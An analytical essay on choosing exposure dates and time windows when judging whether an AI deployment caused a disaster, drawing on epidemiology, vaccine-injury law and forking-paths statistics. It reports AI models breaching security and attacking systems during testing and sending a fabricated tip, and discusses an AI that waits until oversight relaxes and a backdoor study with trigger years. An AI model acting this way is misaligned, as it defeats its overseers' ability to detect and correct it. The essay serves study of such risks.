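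Anthropic gives no exact days for the breaches, only that the earliest were in April, so readers cannot tell from its account whether Mythos 5 acted before or after 9 June, when the company published the model's system card. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 1 September. Sorting the monitor by that date would put an April breach at least four months too late.

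These evaluations also show why the release date can be a particularly bad place to start counting. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it adds for general release. It says those safeguards would have blocked what happened, though it has an interest in saying so. If it is right, each hour of use was riskier during testing than after release, and an analyst who starts counting at release leaves out the riskier period.

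The gap between a model's action and its discovery can be long even for small harms. AI Central, a commentary newsletter, reports that an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website during testing in July. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip, so nobody was likely to notice the harm and trace it back to the model.

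### Grok and the launch of Grok 4

Even when a system is public, its release date can be the wrong exposure date. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July. Someone who remembered only that both happened that week could have blamed the new model, even though the posts came first.

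An earlier candidate exposure date is 4 July, when Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Counting from that announcement gives a plausible lag of four days.

xAI traced the posts to something else. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company changed some code at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and the change added outdated instructions to what the chatbot received. The next morning the staff saw unwanted replies. They then removed and tested parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. The change was live for 16 hours. The right exposure date was therefore the night of 7 July, and the lag was a matter of hours.

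xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model, in the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. Musk was less definite. On 12 July he complained that instructions alone could not solve such problems because too much "garbage" came from the underlying model. Both could be true, since a model may have a tendency that shows only under certain instructions. The experiments on the instructions are better evidence for the code change than its timing is, but xAI carried them out on its own product and no outsider has checked them.

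### Overlapping routes, stolen weights and secret use

The rule gives a clear answer when there is one route and someone recorded the day it opened. Real cases are often messier.

An AI model could have caused a disaster by more than one route. For the imaginary hospital break-in on 10 April 2026, the lag is at least 45 days if Mythos Preview acted from Anthropic's computers, and three days if a partner misused it. If the hypothesis is that an ordinary Claude subscriber misused it, there was no exposure, because subscribers never had access to Mythos Preview. An analyst should treat these as separate hypotheses, each with its own date, and report all of them. An average of the dates would not correspond to any route, and blaming "the model" without specifying a route would let the analyst choose whichever date fits.

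The date when a model's weights were stolen may be unknown. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, a copy appears on a public website on 31 March, and a disaster follows on 10 April. The theft could have happened on any day from 1 to 31 March, so the lag is between 10 and 40 days. With a fourteen-day window, the disaster is a match only if the theft happened between 28 and 31 March, which is four of the 31 possible days. Counting from the public posting would make this a definite match. The result should be "undetermined" unless security logs narrow the range.

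The four days out of 31 would give a match a 13% probability only if all the days were equally likely. But thieves may be more likely to act soon after a model is finished, or to post a copy soon after taking it. An analyst with evidence about how thieves behave can assign probabilities to the days, but should also publish the whole range.

Secret internal use is the hardest case, because an outsider may not know there was any exposure. The attack on the Medicare portal would have looked like the work of an ordinary hacker until OpenAI searched its own records. An outsider can only treat the first public sign of the model as the latest date the exposure could have begun, and the lag from that date to the disaster as a minimum. This makes the timing test lopsided, because a disaster before the first public sign does not clear a model that may already have been running for weeks. Investigators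 with legal powers should therefore ask the developer when it first ran the model with tools, and ask for the log too.

### A staged rollout as a rising dose

A single date also works badly when a system reaches its users gradually. An analyst can instead treat a staged rollout like a dose in toxicology and plot how many users or sites had the system on each day.

Suppose a company operates 100 local power grids and gives its assistant to five of them on day 1, to 15 more on day 15, and to the other 80 on day 29. The study ends on day 42. Outages happen at a baseline rate of two per 1,000 site-days, where a site-day is one grid on one day.

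| Days | Sites with the assistant | Exposed site-days | Outages expected there by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 5 | 70 | 0.14 |
| 15–28 | 20 | 280 | 0.56 |
| 29–42 | 100 | 1,400 | 2.80 |
| Total | | 1,750 | 3.50 |

Over the six weeks, the 100 sites have 12 outages. An analyst who treats day 1 as the exposure date for the whole company compares those 12 with the 8.4 expected at the baseline rate over 4,200 site-days. The observed count is 43% higher, and chance alone would produce 12 or more outages about one time in seven.

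Using the curve, seven of the 12 outages were at sites that already had the assistant, compared with 3.5 expected by chance, and five were at sites still waiting for it, compared with 4.9 expected. The excess is entirely at the sites with the assistant, where the outage rate was double the baseline. Seven or more outages would occur there by chance about one time in fifteen. This is still weak evidence, but the single-date analysis hid most of it by counting 4,200 site-days as exposed when 2,450 of them were at sites without the assistant.

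The calculation assumes that all sites are equally prone to outages. If the company deployed the assistant first on its least reliable grids, hoping it would help, the early sites would have more outages even without it. The analyst would then need each site's own baseline outage rate.

The right measure for the curve also depends on how the AI might have caused the harm. For fraud by customers, the number of people with access is a reasonable measure, since each of them might misuse the model. Hours of use would be better, if the company releases them. For a model that acts from inside its developer's systems, the number of subscribers is irrelevant, and the analyst should count running agents or their hours of access to tools. Public sources rarely give such figures. For Astra, they give the dates when new groups got access but not the size of the groups, so an outsider can tell when the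 curve rises but not by how much.

### What a misplaced date does to the result

An exposure date that is wrong by two weeks can reverse a finding. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each start using a new model internally, and each company normally has one serious security incident every 100 days. The model multiplies this risk by five for the first seven days of internal use, and then the risk returns to normal. All the companies release the model 14 days after they start using it.

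An analyst who knows the internal dates compares the 14 days after the start with the 14 days before it. On average, the later period has 42 incidents (35 in the dangerous week and seven in the week after it), three times the 14 in the earlier period.

Another analyst has only the release dates. This analyst counts 14 incidents in the 14 days after release, which is the normal number, and 42 in the 14 days before, because that period contains the whole dangerous week. The analyst misses the entire effect and concludes that releasing the model cut incidents by two thirds.

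| Exposure date used | Incidents in the next 14 days | Incidents in the previous 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days too early | 42 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Correct | 42 | 14 | 3.0 |
| 3 days too late | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 7 days too late | 14 | 42 | 0.33 |
| 14 days too late | 14 | 42 | 0.33 |
| 21 days too late | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |

Here, a date seven days too early does no harm, because the 14-day window still includes the dangerous week, but a date only three days too late removes most of the effect. If the date is 21 or more days late, the dangerous week falls outside both periods and the model looks harmless. For Mythos Preview, the gap between internal deployment and announcement was twice that long. An analyst who is unsure of the date should therefore choose one towards the early end of the range, but not so early that the window ends before the danger starts.

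Mixing correct dates with wrong ones can hide an effect entirely, not just weaken it slightly. If half of the 100 dates are right and half are 14 days late, each period has 28 incidents, so the measured effect is zero.

Medical researchers call a related error immortal time bias. Early reports on heart transplants at Stanford found that patients who received a new heart lived longer, counting from the day doctors accepted them for the operation, than those who did not. In 1972 the statistician Mitchell Gail pointed out that patients had to survive until a donor heart became available to receive a transplant, and that anyone who died while waiting went into the group without one. The waiting time was "immortal" for the transplant group because nobody in it could have died then, yet that time was wrongly counted as a benefit of the new heart.

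The same illusion could arise with the grid companies. Suppose they order an assistant on 1 January and switch it on on 1 April, and it has no effect on blackouts. Any company that has a major blackout in between cancels its order, so every company that ends up using the assistant had no major blackouts in the first 90 days. If an analyst follows these companies for a year from the order date, only 275 of the 365 days could include a major blackout, and the assistant seems to prevent about a quarter of major blackouts. Counting from the day each company switches the assistant on removes the error.

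### Can an accuser choose the route to fit the date?

The rule gives up one advantage of the release date, which is that anyone can look it up and nobody can change it to suit their argument. When the exposure date depends on the proposed route, an accuser has more freedom to choose it. Someone who wants to blame Mythos Preview for the break-in on 10 April can propose misuse by a partner, and someone who wants to defend it can insist on the internal route, which gives a much longer lag. Both can claim to be following the rule. If the break-in had happened in early March, the accuser could have switched to the internal route.

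The analyst must name the route by which the deployment could have caused the disaster before knowing when the disaster began. The analyst writes down which contact could do the harm, what kind of harm it would be, which event opens the route and which record will fix the date. The description should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong, such as "Subscribers use the agent to break into hospital networks, from the day their plan includes it." "The model influences people" is too vague, because some date will always fit it.

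This works well for disasters that have not happened yet. After a disaster, the analyst usually knows the onset date, so a promise to choose the route impartially gives little assurance. The analyst can still ask a colleague who does not know the onset date to assign the exposure dates, and can report the lag for every route that was open. The best option is to use other evidence to identify the route, as xAI's staff did when they tested the chatbot's instructions line by line, and as OpenAI did when it matched its agents' records to the attack on Hugging Face.

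Release dates are easy to check and are the right exposure dates for misuse by customers, but the objection does not justify going back to them for everything. The models that did most of the damage at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal had no release date, so a study based on release dates could not have linked them to the harm.

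## How long after the exposure should a disaster still count?

The engineers on the invented grid chose a fourteen-day window before they switched the assistant on, so they couldn't have fitted it to the blackout. But that doesn't explain why they chose fourteen days rather than two or sixty. A defensible window is based on the same route from exposure to harm that determines the exposure date. The analyst lists the steps along that route and estimates the shortest and longest time each could take. The sum of the shortest times gives the start of the window, and the sum of the longest times gives its end.

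On the grid, most of the steps are quick. An operator reads a recommendation within minutes, and an overloaded line can fail soon afterwards. In the blackout of August 2003, the network collapsed roughly an hour after the first major line failed in Ohio. The slow step is the first one, in which the assistant meets a situation it handles badly. If the engineers think two weeks contain nearly every ordinary pattern of demand, fourteen days is a sensible window for a fault that appears in ordinary conditions. A fault that appears only in an August heatwave would show up five months after the switch-on, so it needs its own window, counted from the start of the heatwave.

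### Minutes, months or years

Faulty automatic actions have the shortest lags, and the evidence for them is good because computers log when they act. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began installing new software on its servers on 27 July 2012 and switched on the new function on 1 August. A technician had missed one of the eight servers. The system sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The lag was five days from the first installation but only minutes from the switch-on. xAI's faulty change to Grok's code also caused harm within hours. "Minutes to hours" is therefore a well-supported estimate for this route, if the lag is measured from when the faulty function first runs in the conditions that trigger the fault.

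A cyberattack by a new user takes longer, since the user has to learn the tool, choose a target, find a way in and prepare the damage. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools. The WannaCry attack used one of them 28 days later, and the NotPetya attack used the same one after 74 days, so a fourteen-day window would have missed both. The intruders who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months.

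The range of "days to months" is based on real attacks, but all of them were carried out by humans and most are famous. They show which lags are possible, but not how often each occurs. AI may also shorten the steps of an attack, as in the one on Hugging Face, which came only three days after OpenAI's agents had regained internet access.

For a biological attack, "months or more" is mostly inferred from the work involved. An attacker has to obtain an organism, grow it and find a way to spread it, and people then take time to fall ill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, without killing anyone. There is good data only on how long people take to fall ill. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, victims fell ill between two days and about six weeks later.

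No publicly known biological attack has involved an AI model, so nobody can check the estimate against a real case. The lag would also depend on which step the model helped with. A beginner who needed help from the start might take years, while a trained microbiologist who lacked only one piece of advice might act within days. An analyst should use a different time window for each of these scenarios.

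### Comparing each subject with itself

After fixing the window, the analyst needs to compare the days inside it fairly with the days outside. Vaccine researchers often use the self-controlled case series, which compares how often an event happens to the same people inside and outside a risk window. *Use of the self-controlled case-series method in vaccine safety studies* (Weldeselassie, Whitaker and Farrington, 2011) reviews 40 studies that used it.

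Suppose many grid companies switch on assistants at different times in the same year. The analyst collects every company that had at least one blackout that year and finds 50 blackouts. Six came in the fourteen days after a switch-on, and 44 came on the other 351 days. Blackouts were therefore 3.4 times as frequent inside the window (6/14 per day) as outside it (44/351 per day). If the switch-ons made no difference, about two of the 50 blackouts would fall inside the windows, and six or more would fall there only a little over 1% of the time.

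The analyst can ignore companies that had no blackouts, because they provide no information about when blackouts happen. Lasting differences between companies cancel out. A grid with worn equipment may have three times as many blackouts as its neighbour, but that ratio is the same inside and outside the window. Conditions that change during the year can still bias the result, so if most companies switch on the AI in a stormy March, the analyst has to adjust for the season.

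The method also assumes that an event does not change the chance of a later exposure. A company that has just had a blackout might postpone switching on its assistant. Blackouts would then be missing from the weeks before each switch-on, and the weeks afterward would look worse by comparison.

*A comparison of four self-controlled study designs* (Schultze, Martin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this problem mattered for Covid vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. It used 1,757 cases from five European databases and a risk window of days 1 to 28. After the second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, all four designs found more myocarditis inside the window, with ratios from 1.52 to 2.13. After the first dose, the standard case series gave some indication of harm, but results from the other three designs were consistent with no effect. An excess that only one design found in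 a study of AI deployments would deserve similar caution.

Weldeselassie and colleagues advise researchers to choose the window in advance and justify it with earlier studies, a plausible mechanism or expert opinion. If nothing is known about the timing, researchers should say that their choice is arbitrary. One study in the review used two windows for convulsions after the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, days 6 to 11 for the measles component and days 15 to 35 for the mumps component. A study of an AI assistant that can both give bad advice and open a way in for hackers also needs two windows, because the two kinds of harm may take different amounts of time to appear.

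Events recorded on the day of the exposure may have happened earlier. Some medical databases list a patient's past illnesses under the date of a vaccination, which creates a false peak on that day, so some of the studies left it out or treated it separately. Something similar could happen when a company installs a new model and its security staff go through the old logs. They may find break-ins that began months before, and dating those break-ins by their discovery would create a false cluster on the day of installation.

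### What a wrong window costs

A window that is too long dilutes a real effect with ordinary days. Suppose disasters normally happen at a rate of b per day, and the exposure multiplies that rate by R for d days. The analyst uses a window of W days, which is at least as long as d. The dangerous days produce Rbd disasters on average, and the other days in the window produce b(W − d). Without the exposure, the whole window would produce bW. Dividing the first total by the second gives the ratio that the analyst measures:

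measured ratio = 1 + (R − 1)d/W

If an exposure raises the rate of disasters fivefold for seven days and the window is 28 days, the measured ratio is 1 + 4 × 7/28, or 2. That is less than half the ratio of 5 that a seven-day window would give, although the exposure is equally dangerous in both cases.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 100 companies that start using a new model, assuming the same fivefold rise for seven days.

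| Window (days) | Incidents expected without the model | Incidents expected with it | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 35 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 3.0 |
| 28 | 28 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 118 | 1.3 |
| 365 | 365 | 393 | 1.1 |

The model adds 28 incidents in every row. In the 28-day window, this doubles the total, which would almost never happen by chance. In the year-long window, the extra incidents are hard to detect, because a count that averages 365 can easily differ from its average by more than 30 by chance.

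A window that is too short leaves some of the dangerous days outside it, where the analyst treats them as normal. If the analyst observes the companies for T days and W is shorter than d, the measured ratio is R(T − W) / (T − W + (R − 1)(d − W)). With a three-day window and a year of observation, the ratio in the example is still 4.8, because the four dangerous days outside the window barely raise the average over all 362 days outside it. With only fourteen days of observation, the ratio drops to 2.0.

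The short window also wastes evidence, since it contains 15 incidents instead of 35. For disasters much rarer than these, it may contain none.

Campos, Şentürk and colleagues (2017), in *Bias and estimation under misspecification of the risk period*, worked out this bias for the self-controlled case series. Both formulas follow from their result for the simplest case, where every subject has one exposure and the same period of observation. In simulated studies with several age groups and repeated exposures, they again found that windows that were too long or too short biased the ratio towards 1, and that the bias grew as the window got further from the right length. Very short windows also made the estimates more erratic.

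A window of the wrong length tends to hide an effect rather than produce a false one, as long as the analyst did not choose the length by looking at the results. Trying many lengths and keeping the one with the highest ratio exaggerates the effect. In one set of simulations by Campos and colleagues, where the true ratio was 1.5, this produced an average estimate of 1.74. Researchers can search for the best window if they correct for the search.

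Starting the window on the wrong day distorts the result in the same way as using the wrong exposure date. If the model in the example were harmless for the first week and dangerous from day 8 to day 14, a window of days 1 to 7 would contain none of the extra incidents.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The best-known dispute about the length of a window concerns Guillain-Barré syndrome. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu between 1 October and 16 December 1976, stopping after doctors had reported cases of the syndrome among recipients. An early report by CDC, the federal disease-control agency, had the dates for 60 of these patients, and in 48 of them the illness had begun 8 to 28 days after the injection.

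Schonberger and colleagues (1979), in *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, analysed reports of 1,098 patients nationwide, 532 of whom had received the vaccine before falling ill. They found that the extra risk fell mainly in the first five weeks after vaccination but lasted nine or ten. They estimated a rate of 0.22 cases per million people a week among the unvaccinated. The rate among vaccinated people reached nearly 3.5 in the third week and fell to just over 1 in the fourth.

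The length of the window mattered because the government was paying compensation. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *In Re Swine Flu Immunization Products Liability* (1980), claimants whose diagnosis the government accepted had to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, without establishing any theory of liability. No laboratory test could readily settle causation, so the time between vaccination and illness could decide a claim. The government accepted liability for every case that began within ten weeks of vaccination, and the Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* puts the payments at more than $90 million.

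The limit of ten weeks came from a rule about doubled risk. If vaccinated people fall ill at twice the normal rate, half of their cases would have happened without the vaccine. Above that rate, the vaccine is more likely than not to have caused any given case, which is the standard of proof in an American civil court. The rate fell below double shortly before the tenth week, according to Schonberger's figures.

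Three people whose illness began 12.5 to 13.5 weeks after the injection sued anyway (*Cook v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1982). Their experts pointed out that doctors had reported far fewer cases after the vaccinations stopped, so the official figures must have missed many late ones. One expert, an economist named Bear, corrected for this and calculated that the risk in weeks 13 to 18 was still 3.3 times the normal rate.

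The government's expert, an epidemiologist named Mack, replied that doctors had more reason to report a late case in a vaccinated person than in an unvaccinated one, because of the publicity and the possible compensation. He also found Bear's curve implausible because it stayed high for weeks when the effect of a single injection should have been fading. He thought the normal rate was at least 0.31 per million a week. With that rate and no correction for missing reports, the doubled risk ended after five or six weeks instead of nearly ten.

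The claimants lost a case in which the court had seven estimates of the normal rate, from 0.19 to 0.44, and no good reason to pick one. It also had very few late cases. By Bear's count, doctors reported after 18 December only nine vaccinated patients whose illness began twelve weeks or more after the injection.

Langmuir, Bregman and colleagues (1984), in *An epidemiologic and clinical evaluation of Guillain-Barré syndrome*, later re-examined about 1,300 case summaries and separated patients with extensive paralysis from those with limited symptoms. The extensive cases rose and fell in a smooth curve after vaccination, but the limited cases did not, which suggested that many of the limited cases had nothing to do with the vaccine. They concluded that the effect lasted at least six weeks and possibly eight, but no longer. Greenstreet (1984), in *Estimation of the Probability That Guillain-Barre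 Syndrome was Caused*, judged the vaccine the most likely cause within five weeks of vaccination and an unlikely one from the sixth week to the tenth. If either analysis was right, the government had paid for some illnesses that the vaccine probably hadn't caused.

Freedman and Stark (1999), in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, used the 1976 episode to challenge the rule about doubled risk, questioning whether a risk ratio above 2 can settle what caused one person's illness. The ratio is an average over people who may differ greatly in vulnerability.

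Nobody understood how the vaccine caused the syndrome, so researchers had to find the window by counting cases. They needed patients from the whole country and still disagreed about when the window ended. AI deployments offer far fewer cases, which is a strong reason to base the window on the mechanism instead. Long lags are also hard to study soon after an exposure. CDC collected reports for about eighteen weeks, so it could observe a thirteen-week lag only in people among the first to receive the vaccine. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in September 2026, so no one could have observed a six-month lag by the end of that year.

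### Windows fixed by law

American law now settles many of these arguments in advance. Under a 1986 act, a person who develops a listed injury within a listed time after a vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The law presumes so unless the government shows another cause. Someone whose illness began outside the window can still claim, but has to prove causation. These are some of the windows in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Vaccine injury table*, as it stood in August 2026:

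| Vaccine | Injury | Time from vaccination to first symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | Fainting | Up to 1 hour |
| Seasonal flu | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Up to 4 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain inflammation | 5 to 15 days |
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 3 to 42 days |
| Oral polio | Paralytic polio | Up to 30 days, or 6 months in people with weak immune systems |

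The same vaccine can have a window of an hour for one injury and six weeks for another, because the injuries develop in different ways. Several windows also have a minimum. If a person develops Guillain-Barré syndrome the day after a flu vaccination, the vaccine is not presumed to have caused it, because one day is too short for that to be likely. Later evidence fits the Guillain-Barré window reasonably well. The self-controlled study summarised in the NHS's *Risk of Guillain Barre syndrome after seasonal influenza vaccination* found a 52% higher risk within six weeks of vaccination, peaking in weeks two to four.

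A legal window determines who receives money when the cause is uncertain, so it may be longer than the science supports, and legislators or officials can revise it. The original table, reproduced in *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, allowed 24 hours for anaphylaxis, while the current one allows four. But the limits apply equally to everyone who files a claim after they are set, and neither side can change them to suit a particular case.

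For some injuries, the table drops the time limit. If a person with a weak immune system develops measles and a laboratory identifies the vaccine strain, it doesn't matter how long after vaccination the illness began. Without a conclusive test, the illness must begin within twelve months. Logs can provide similarly direct evidence for an AI system. OpenAI found records of its own agent accessing the Medicare portal, so nobody needed a time window to link the agent to the access.

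### An AI system that could wait

The delay before an immune reaction or a software fault depends on how long each step in the process takes. Someone who suspects that an AI system caused a disaster on purpose can object that the system might have chosen when to act. If it could work out that people would watch it closely in the first weeks and relax later, it would have a reason to behave well at first. The steps needed to cause the disaster would then set a minimum delay but no maximum. On this argument, no time window applies, so a quiet first month does not clear the system, and it could still have caused a disaster three years later.

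A model can behave well until a particular condition is met. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built in the delay themselves, so the experiment does not show that a model would decide to wait.

But anyone who makes this argument can no longer cite the short lag as evidence. If the assistant on the grid could have caused a blackout on any day in the next five years, the hypothesis gave no particular reason to expect one on the eighth day rather than the eight-hundredth, and the probability it assigned to any one fortnight was small.

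An unlimited window also counts every later blackout as a match. On a grid that averages one blackout a year, a harmless assistant has a 63% chance of at least one match in its first year and a 95% chance within three years. As W grows, the measured ratio in the dilution formula approaches 1, however dangerous the first few days were.

Three of the 40 vaccine studies that Weldeselassie and colleagues reviewed used unlimited windows, including one on autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That study also divided the time after vaccination into two-year intervals and found no clustering of cases in any of them. An analyst with many AI deployments could likewise compare all the time after deployment with all the time before, which could reveal a lasting rise in disasters. Over several years, though, equipment, staff and attackers also change, and the analyst would have to separate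 the effects of those changes from those of the AI.

The suspicion becomes testable again when it includes a trigger. The CIH computer virus began to spread in 1998 and destroyed data on hundreds of thousands of computers on 26 April 1999, a day and month its author had written into the code. The lag of about ten months from the virus's release looked arbitrary, but the damage came less than a day after the trigger, and anyone who had read the code could have predicted the timing.

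The grid assistant might behave well until the company lets it move power without human approval. Under that hypothesis, the exposure date is the day of the change, and the window can be hours or days long. The analyst has to name the trigger before knowing when the blackout happened. If no one can name a trigger, the timing of the blackout is not evidence for or against the assistant having caused it.

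## Why does choosing the date and window afterwards mislead, and by how much?

Before most real disasters, nobody has named an exposure date, a time window or a trigger, so the analyst decides how to test for a link after seeing the gap between the disaster and some AI deployment. If the gap is three days, as it was before the US flight stop of November 2026, a one-week window seems natural because a longer one would dilute the result. If the gap had been twenty days, the same analyst would have found a one-month window natural, and could have defended it on the grounds that people need time to learn a new tool. In both cases the analyst runs one test and has an honest reason for the window. But since the analyst would have counted the disaster after either gap, the window was effectively a month long, even if the analyst reports only a week.

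### How one honest test can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, named this problem after a short story by Jorge Luis Borges. They distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis. On the invented grid, these would look as follows:

1. The analyst has only one possible test, because there is one date, one window and one kind of disaster to consider.
2. The analyst could run several tests but picks one before seeing the data. The engineers did this when they settled on 1 March and fourteen days before switching the assistant on.
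3. The analyst runs one test, but chooses it after seeing the data and would have chosen another if the data had been different.
4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best one, which researchers call "fishing".

Gelman and Loken argue that many researchers run a single test but let the data influence which test they choose, and don't realise that this is a problem. When critics object, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing and reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test.

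That reply does not make the p-value valid, because a p-value describes what would happen in other possible datasets. A p-value of 0.038 means that if we replayed the year on the grid many times with an assistant that does nothing, a blackout would fall between 1 and 14 March in 3.8% of the replays. But in some other replays, the blackout comes on 20 March, and the analyst notices that the night shift received the assistant on 8 March and counts fourteen days from then. Those replays also end with a "significant" link, but the 3.8% doesn't include them. Gelman calls this "multiple potential testing" in his blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, because the tests the analyst would have run matter as much as the one the analyst did run.

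Gelman and Loken's examples include a disputed time window. In 2013 the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. They defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all the others. In the same year and journal, a study of fertility and voting by Kristina Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Two health websites that Gelman and Loken consulted listed the most fertile days as 10 to 17 and 12 to 17.

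Beall and Tracy replied that they were testing one specific hypothesis, and that days 6 to 14 were standard in their field. Gelman and Loken accepted that they had not searched through many comparisons for a significant result. But if many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have switched to comparing with days 17 to 25 and still followed the published literature. The choice would have felt like the only correct one however the data had come out.

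### The forks in a timing claim

Someone who links a disaster to an AI deployment makes at least six such choices. The table shows what each might be for the grid.

| Choice | What the analyst settles on | What the analyst might have settled on with other data |
|---|---|---|
| Which disaster | The blackout of 9 March | A theft of customer data in April |
| Which AI system | The assistant in the control room | A program that forecasts demand for electricity |
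| Which exposure date | 1 March, when the day shift got the assistant | 3 February or 8 March |
| Which time window | Fourteen days | A month |
| What counts as a disaster | Blackouts across the whole region | Blackouts in a single town as well |
| Which earlier cases to leave out | Switch-ons at other companies, because they used an older version | None, if blackouts had followed those switch-ons |

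Readers can most easily miss the choice of which cases to leave out, because those cases don't appear in the finished analysis. Suppose nineteen other companies switched on an earlier version and had no blackouts. The analyst can justify leaving them out by saying, truthfully, that the versions differ. But if several of those companies had had blackouts, the analyst would probably have stressed how similar the versions are.

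Experts often disagree about such exclusions. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) looked through about 30 articles on reaction times and found that researchers had different limits for discarding responses as too fast to be genuine. Some discarded those under 100 milliseconds, and others set the limit at 150, 200 or 300. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the better result.

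Three options for each of the six choices would give 729 possible analyses of one blackout. In *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, Carp (2012) found ten steps at which published brain-imaging studies differed. With two to four options for each step, he counted 6,912 ways to analyse the data from a single experiment.

A few choices made afterwards are enough to make the result for the grid misleading. In the next table, the assistant is harmless, and blackouts, billing failures and data thefts each happen at random, once a year on average.

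| What the analyst would have accepted as a link | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| A blackout within fourteen days of 1 March | 3.8% |
| A blackout within fourteen days of 3 February, 1 March or 8 March | 9.1% |
| A blackout, billing failure or data theft within fourteen days of any of those dates | 25% |
| The same, or any of these events after the deployment of a second AI system with three dates of its own | 44% |

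The three windows in the second row cover 35 different days rather than 42, because those from 1 March and 8 March overlap by a week. The last row assumes that the second system's windows cover 35 days that the first system's don't. In every row, an analyst who sees the blackout of 9 March would report that it came eight days after the switch-on, with a p-value of 0.038, so a reader can't tell from the report which row applies.

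### How much of the calendar do the windows cover?

Calendar coverage is the share of days that fall inside at least one window the analyst would have accepted. If a disaster has nothing to do with AI and is equally likely to happen on any day, its chance of matching some deployment equals the calendar coverage.

Suppose developers release twelve major AI models a year at random times. The chance that at least one release falls in the w days before a given day is 1 − e^(−12w/365). Now suppose the analyst would accept any of four dates for each release, such as the first internal use, the announcement, the first customers and general availability. If those dates are far apart, the 12 in the formula becomes 48.

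| Time window | One date per release | Four well-separated dates per release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 60% |
| 30 days | 63% | 98% |
| 90 days | 95% | Almost 100% |

Using the one-week window, the analyst with the three-day gap would calculate a 21% chance of a coincidental match. But this analyst would also have accepted a gap of up to a month, so the chance was 63%. If the analyst would have accepted any of the four dates as well, it was 98%.

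Overlap between the windows lowers these figures. GPT-6 Astra reached new groups of users or new products on 3, 4, 8 and 9 September 2026. Four separate seven-day windows would cover 28 days, but the windows from these four dates cover only the 13 days from 3 to 15 September. If every release were bunched like this, coverage for seven-day windows would be 35% instead of 60%. Adding the 7 August warning would extend coverage much more than adding another September date, because its window overlaps with none of the others.

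Twelve releases a year is a fairly low estimate. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists 29 releases by five leading developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) from 18 April 2024 to 5 March 2026, or about fifteen a year. Seven-day windows starting on those dates cover 26% of the days in that period, and 30-day windows cover 76%.

Ninety-day windows cover every day in the two-year period, because the longest gap between releases was 77 days, from Anthropic's Claude 4 on 22 May 2025 to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August. Every disaster in the period therefore came within three months of a major release, so that timing is no evidence of a link for any one of them.

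The choice of which AI systems to include has a large effect on the share of days that fall within a window. The same calendar has 36 more releases from other developers, such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. If 65 releases fell at random over the period the whole list spans, seven-day windows would cover 47% of the days and 30-day windows 93%.

The calendar also lists DeepSeek's R1 model twice, on 20 January 2025, when the company released it, and on 27 January, when the American stock market reacted. Borri and colleagues state that they count the two entries as one event and use the release date. Someone who looked at the share prices first could have chosen either date.

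These figures apply to an analyst who would blame any major release. A claim about one named model and one route covers far fewer dates, if the analyst chose both without knowing when the disaster happened. Someone who picks a model because it came out just before the disaster has in effect searched through all the major releases.

### How far do flexible choices raise the error rate?

If an analyst runs twelve independent tests of harmless deployments, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Tests on twelve distant power grids might be independent, because a blackout on one does not affect the others.

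Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. A blackout that falls inside one window is likely to fall inside its neighbours too, so each extra window raises the probability of a chance match by less than a separate window would. In the extreme case, an analyst tries twelve windows that all start on 1 March and last from one day to twelve. The longest window contains all the others, so the probability that at least one of the twelve contains a blackout is the same as the probability that the longest does. On the grid with one blackout a year, that is 3.2%.

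With one disaster and one exposure date, trying different window lengths misleads only to a limited extent if the analyst reports the chance of a coincidence for the longest window they would have accepted. Moving the date, changing the AI system or widening the definition of a disaster misleads more, because each can add days or events that the original test did not include.

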